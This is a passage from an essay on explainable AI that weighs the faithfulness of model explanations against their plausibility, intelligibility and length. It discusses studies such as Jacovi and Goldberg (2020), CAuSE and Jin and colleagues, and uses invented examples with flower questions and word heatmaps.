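The trade-off argument would be better if it claimed that people misunderstand faithful explanations, rather than that they can't understand them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives grounds for this version. People explain each other's behavior through beliefs and goals, and interpret a model's behavior the same way. Someone who sees a few highlighted words in a text may assume that the model summarized the text and based its decision on the summary.

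The researchers studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second uses only those words to give the answer. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the second component received no other text. But the first component may have already determined the answer. In an invented example, a movie review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The first component classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed". A reader will think the system merely misinterpreted "disappointed", although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the verdict.

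The first component could also encode its decision in the positions of the selected words. To test this possibility, Jacovi and Goldberg gave another network only the positions and had it guess the system's answer. It guessed correctly for 69 percent of movie reviews with one system and 54 percent with another, compared with 50 percent for chance. They say that nothing prevents the systems from using such a code, but that the results don't prove they did.

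People can make a similar mistake with a heatmap for the flower question. If "flower" is the brightest word, many will assume that the network found the flower and checked its color. The heatmap is accurate, but they infer a sensible procedure that the network never followed. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on the psychology of how people make sense of events to argue that once they have a plausible account, they tend not to look for a more accurate one.

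Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users want to understand a decision rather than be persuaded of it, and that a system which aims to persuade turns an honest mistake into something like a lie. Instead of making explanations more plausible, they would make the procedure match what users will take the highlight to mean. Their system first answers from the full text, then selects words, then checks that those words alone produce the same answer. Users can then correctly treat the highlighted words as sufficient evidence for the answer.

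Input reduction follows the same three steps, so it supports the sentence "The word 'flower' was enough for the answer 'yellow'", but not the stronger claim "It read only the word 'flower'". Either sentence is harder to misread than a highlighted word. The misunderstanding therefore comes largely from the form of the explanation, and adding information can often correct it without making the explanation less accurate.

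### Experiments that score both properties

Distinguishing plausibility from intelligibility resolves only part of the trade-off. If a model answers for bad reasons, a faithful and reasonably complete explanation must be implausible. No explanation method can change that without hiding something, but retraining the model can, and VisFIS attempts this. How often faithfulness and plausibility conflict is an empirical question, and a few experiments have scored the same explanations for both.

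In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared six attribution methods on text classifiers. They measured faithfulness by removing words, and plausibility by comparing each method's ranking of the words with GPT-4's ranking. Shapley values and LIME were the most faithful overall, and for both methods more than 60 percent of the top four words were also in GPT-4's top four. Lu and Ma conclude that methods can aim for both properties at once.

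The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because sentences in two of the datasets average only seven to nine words. Two people who each picked four words at random from a sentence of 7.4 words would agree on about 54 percent of them. Agreement over the full rankings was weak. GPT-4's rankings may also differ from a person's, although they correlated at 0.71 to 0.86 with those of one researcher.

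Comprehensiveness measures an explanation's faithfulness by removing the words it marks as important. On a dataset of newsgroup posts, GPT-4's explanations of one classifier had an average comprehensiveness of 0.58, compared with 0.44 for attention and 0.22 for integrated gradients. GPT-4 was given the classifier's answer but not how it was computed. The classifier apparently relied on many of the words a sensible reader would choose, so a plausible guess was fairly faithful.

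*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) also reports that faithfulness and plausibility rise together in language models' own explanations. GPT-4o judged plausibility, and the sample was small. Larger models tended to do better on both, so the correlation may mostly show that better models write better explanations. It doesn't show how making one model's explanations more plausible would affect their faithfulness.

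Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, found the opposite pattern on VQA. They took four image-and-text classifiers and trained a small language model to write explanations from each classifier's internal representation. One version learned only to imitate human explanations. The CAuSE version also learned to reproduce the classifier's answers, including when the researchers swapped in internal values from a different input. The table shows each score for the imitation version and then for CAuSE:

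| Classifier | Agreement with its answers | Agreement after internal changes | Word overlap with human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 84.2 → 74.5 | 59.1 → 60.4 | 0.43 → 0.24 |
| VisualBERT | 87.5 → 87.8 | 11.4 → 40.2 | 0.57 → 0.33 |
| FLAVA | 97.4 → 80.4 | 41.5 → 44.9 | 0.55 → 0.13 |
| Qwen-VL | 59.8 → 61.2 | 18.3 → 28.7 | 0.31 → 0.23 |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. The last two columns support this, since one score rose and the other fell for every classifier. But ordinary agreement, which they also use to measure faithfulness, fell for two of the four classifiers. For FLAVA, the explanations lost a great deal on two measures and gained little on the third, which looks more like damage from training than a trade-off.

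More fundamentally, both agreement scores concern the answer, not the reason for it. One classifier answered yes to the question "Is a storm going on?" The CAuSE explanation was "yes because it is black and white", and the imitation version's was "the answer is in the sky above the clouds". The researchers count the first as faithful because it contains the classifier's answer. They suggest that it also reveals a shortcut. It may, but they don't report whether the classifier's answer changed for a color version of the picture. Sun notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary.

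The same study comes close to measuring intelligibility. Two annotators rated from 1 to 5 how coherently explanations justified the classifier's answer, whether or not a person would have reasoned that way. On the VQA data, CAuSE averaged 2.53 and the imitation version 1.90, although CAuSE's explanations were less fluent and less like human ones. The annotators rated only 150 explanations across three datasets, and the imitation version did slightly better on one of the other datasets. Still, if people could follow only human-like reasons, one would expect the imitation version to have scored higher on the VQA data.

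### Whether plausibility should be a goal

Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. In a review they cite, plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of the 181 papers that quantitatively evaluated a new method. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) still lists plausibility among the qualities an explanation should have, because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret.

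Jin and colleagues' main objection is that explanations which are easy to accept also make wrong answers easy to accept. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, a person working with the AI can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. A simple case with invented numbers shows why. The AI is right 80 percent of the time and the person 70 percent, and whenever the person rejects the AI's answer, they use their own. If plausible explanations lead them to accept 90 percent of answers, right or wrong, their accuracy is

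0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79 percent

This is a weighted average of 80 and 70, so no rate of acceptance can raise it above 80. But suppose the explanations are more plausible when the AI is right, and the person accepts 95 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they accept 76 right ones and reject 16, on which they are right 70 percent of the time. Their accuracy is then

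76 + 0.7 × 16 = 87.2 percent

Plausibility can help people if it varies with correctness. Ying and colleagues found that it did vary this way for their most faithful explanations, but not for their least faithful ones. A researcher who selects the method with the most plausible heatmaps may destroy this signal, because the method that best hides a network's shortcuts will also score highly. Jin and colleagues are therefore right that plausibility shouldn't be used to choose between methods for the same model. Users need not ignore it, though, because they can judge whether a reason is good as long as the explanation reports the model's actual reason.

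### Completeness against length

Faithfulness also conflicts with brevity, and would do so even if every model's reasoning were excellent. In an invented example, a network answers 100 questions about photographs of flowers, and someone describes its behavior in a growing list of rules.

| Rule added to the list | Answers that the list matches |
|---|---|
| It names the main color of the picture | 80 |
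| But it answers "2" if the question begins with "how many" | 87 |
| And "yes" if the question begins with "is" or "are" | 92 |
| And "white" if there is snow in the picture | 95 |
| And "green" if the question mentions leaves | 97 |

The first line is much easier to remember than all five. It is false as a claim about every answer, but "It usually names the main color, in about 80 of 100 cases" is true. A short explanation can leave out detail and still be accurate, as long as it includes how often it holds.

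Whether the longer list is more useful depends on how well people can apply it. If they always apply the single rule correctly, they will predict 80 answers. To do better with the full list, they must apply it correctly more than about 82 percent of the time (80/97), assuming that every slip leads to a wrong prediction. Someone in a hurry might do better with the single rule. Counting matching answers also weights all mistakes equally, but a user who only asks how many flowers there are would benefit only from the second line.

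*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, mentions a proposal to judge each method along a curve, from its most interpretable explanation to its most complete. The table is a small example of such a curve. It makes a single score unnecessary, because a user can stop when another line isn't worth the effort. But the tests with short extracts from movie reviews showed that the shortest explanation isn't always the easiest to understand.

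The conflict is also milder when explaining a single answer than a whole model. If the network has just answered "2", only the line about "how many" matters. An explanation can give that line and leave the others for people who want to know how the network answers other questions.

### Words that matter only together

Sometimes an explanation is incomplete because of its form, and choosing better scores won't help. A word-by-word heatmap has one number per word, so it has no place for the effect of a combination. Suppose that two networks answer "spoon" when asked "What is left of the cup?" These are their invented confidences in that answer when someone deletes one or both of the words "left" and "cup":

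| Words kept | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only "left" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only "cup" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Deleting either word from the full question lowers both networks' confidence by 0.4, so their leave-one-out heatmaps are identical. But each word raises network A's confidence separately, while in network B a word raises confidence only when the other is also present. Removing one word therefore changes the other's score by 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0 in network A and by 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4 in network B. Other attribution methods would divide the effect between the words differently, but one score per word still can't show how much of the effect comes from the pair. Herrewijnen and colleagues criticize faithfulness tests for language models partly because the tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently.

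A short sentence such as "It used 'left' and 'cup' only in combination" conveys the missing information accurately and is easy to understand. In this case, changing the form of the explanation makes it more faithful without making it harder to understand.

Explanations can become too long again when there are many combinations of words. A question of ten words has 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 1,023 non-empty subsets altogether. No one would read a list of 1,023 effects, so someone has to choose which ones to report. They can leave out combinations with almost no effect and lose little information, but omitting a large effect because it makes the model look foolish would hide what a user most needs to know.
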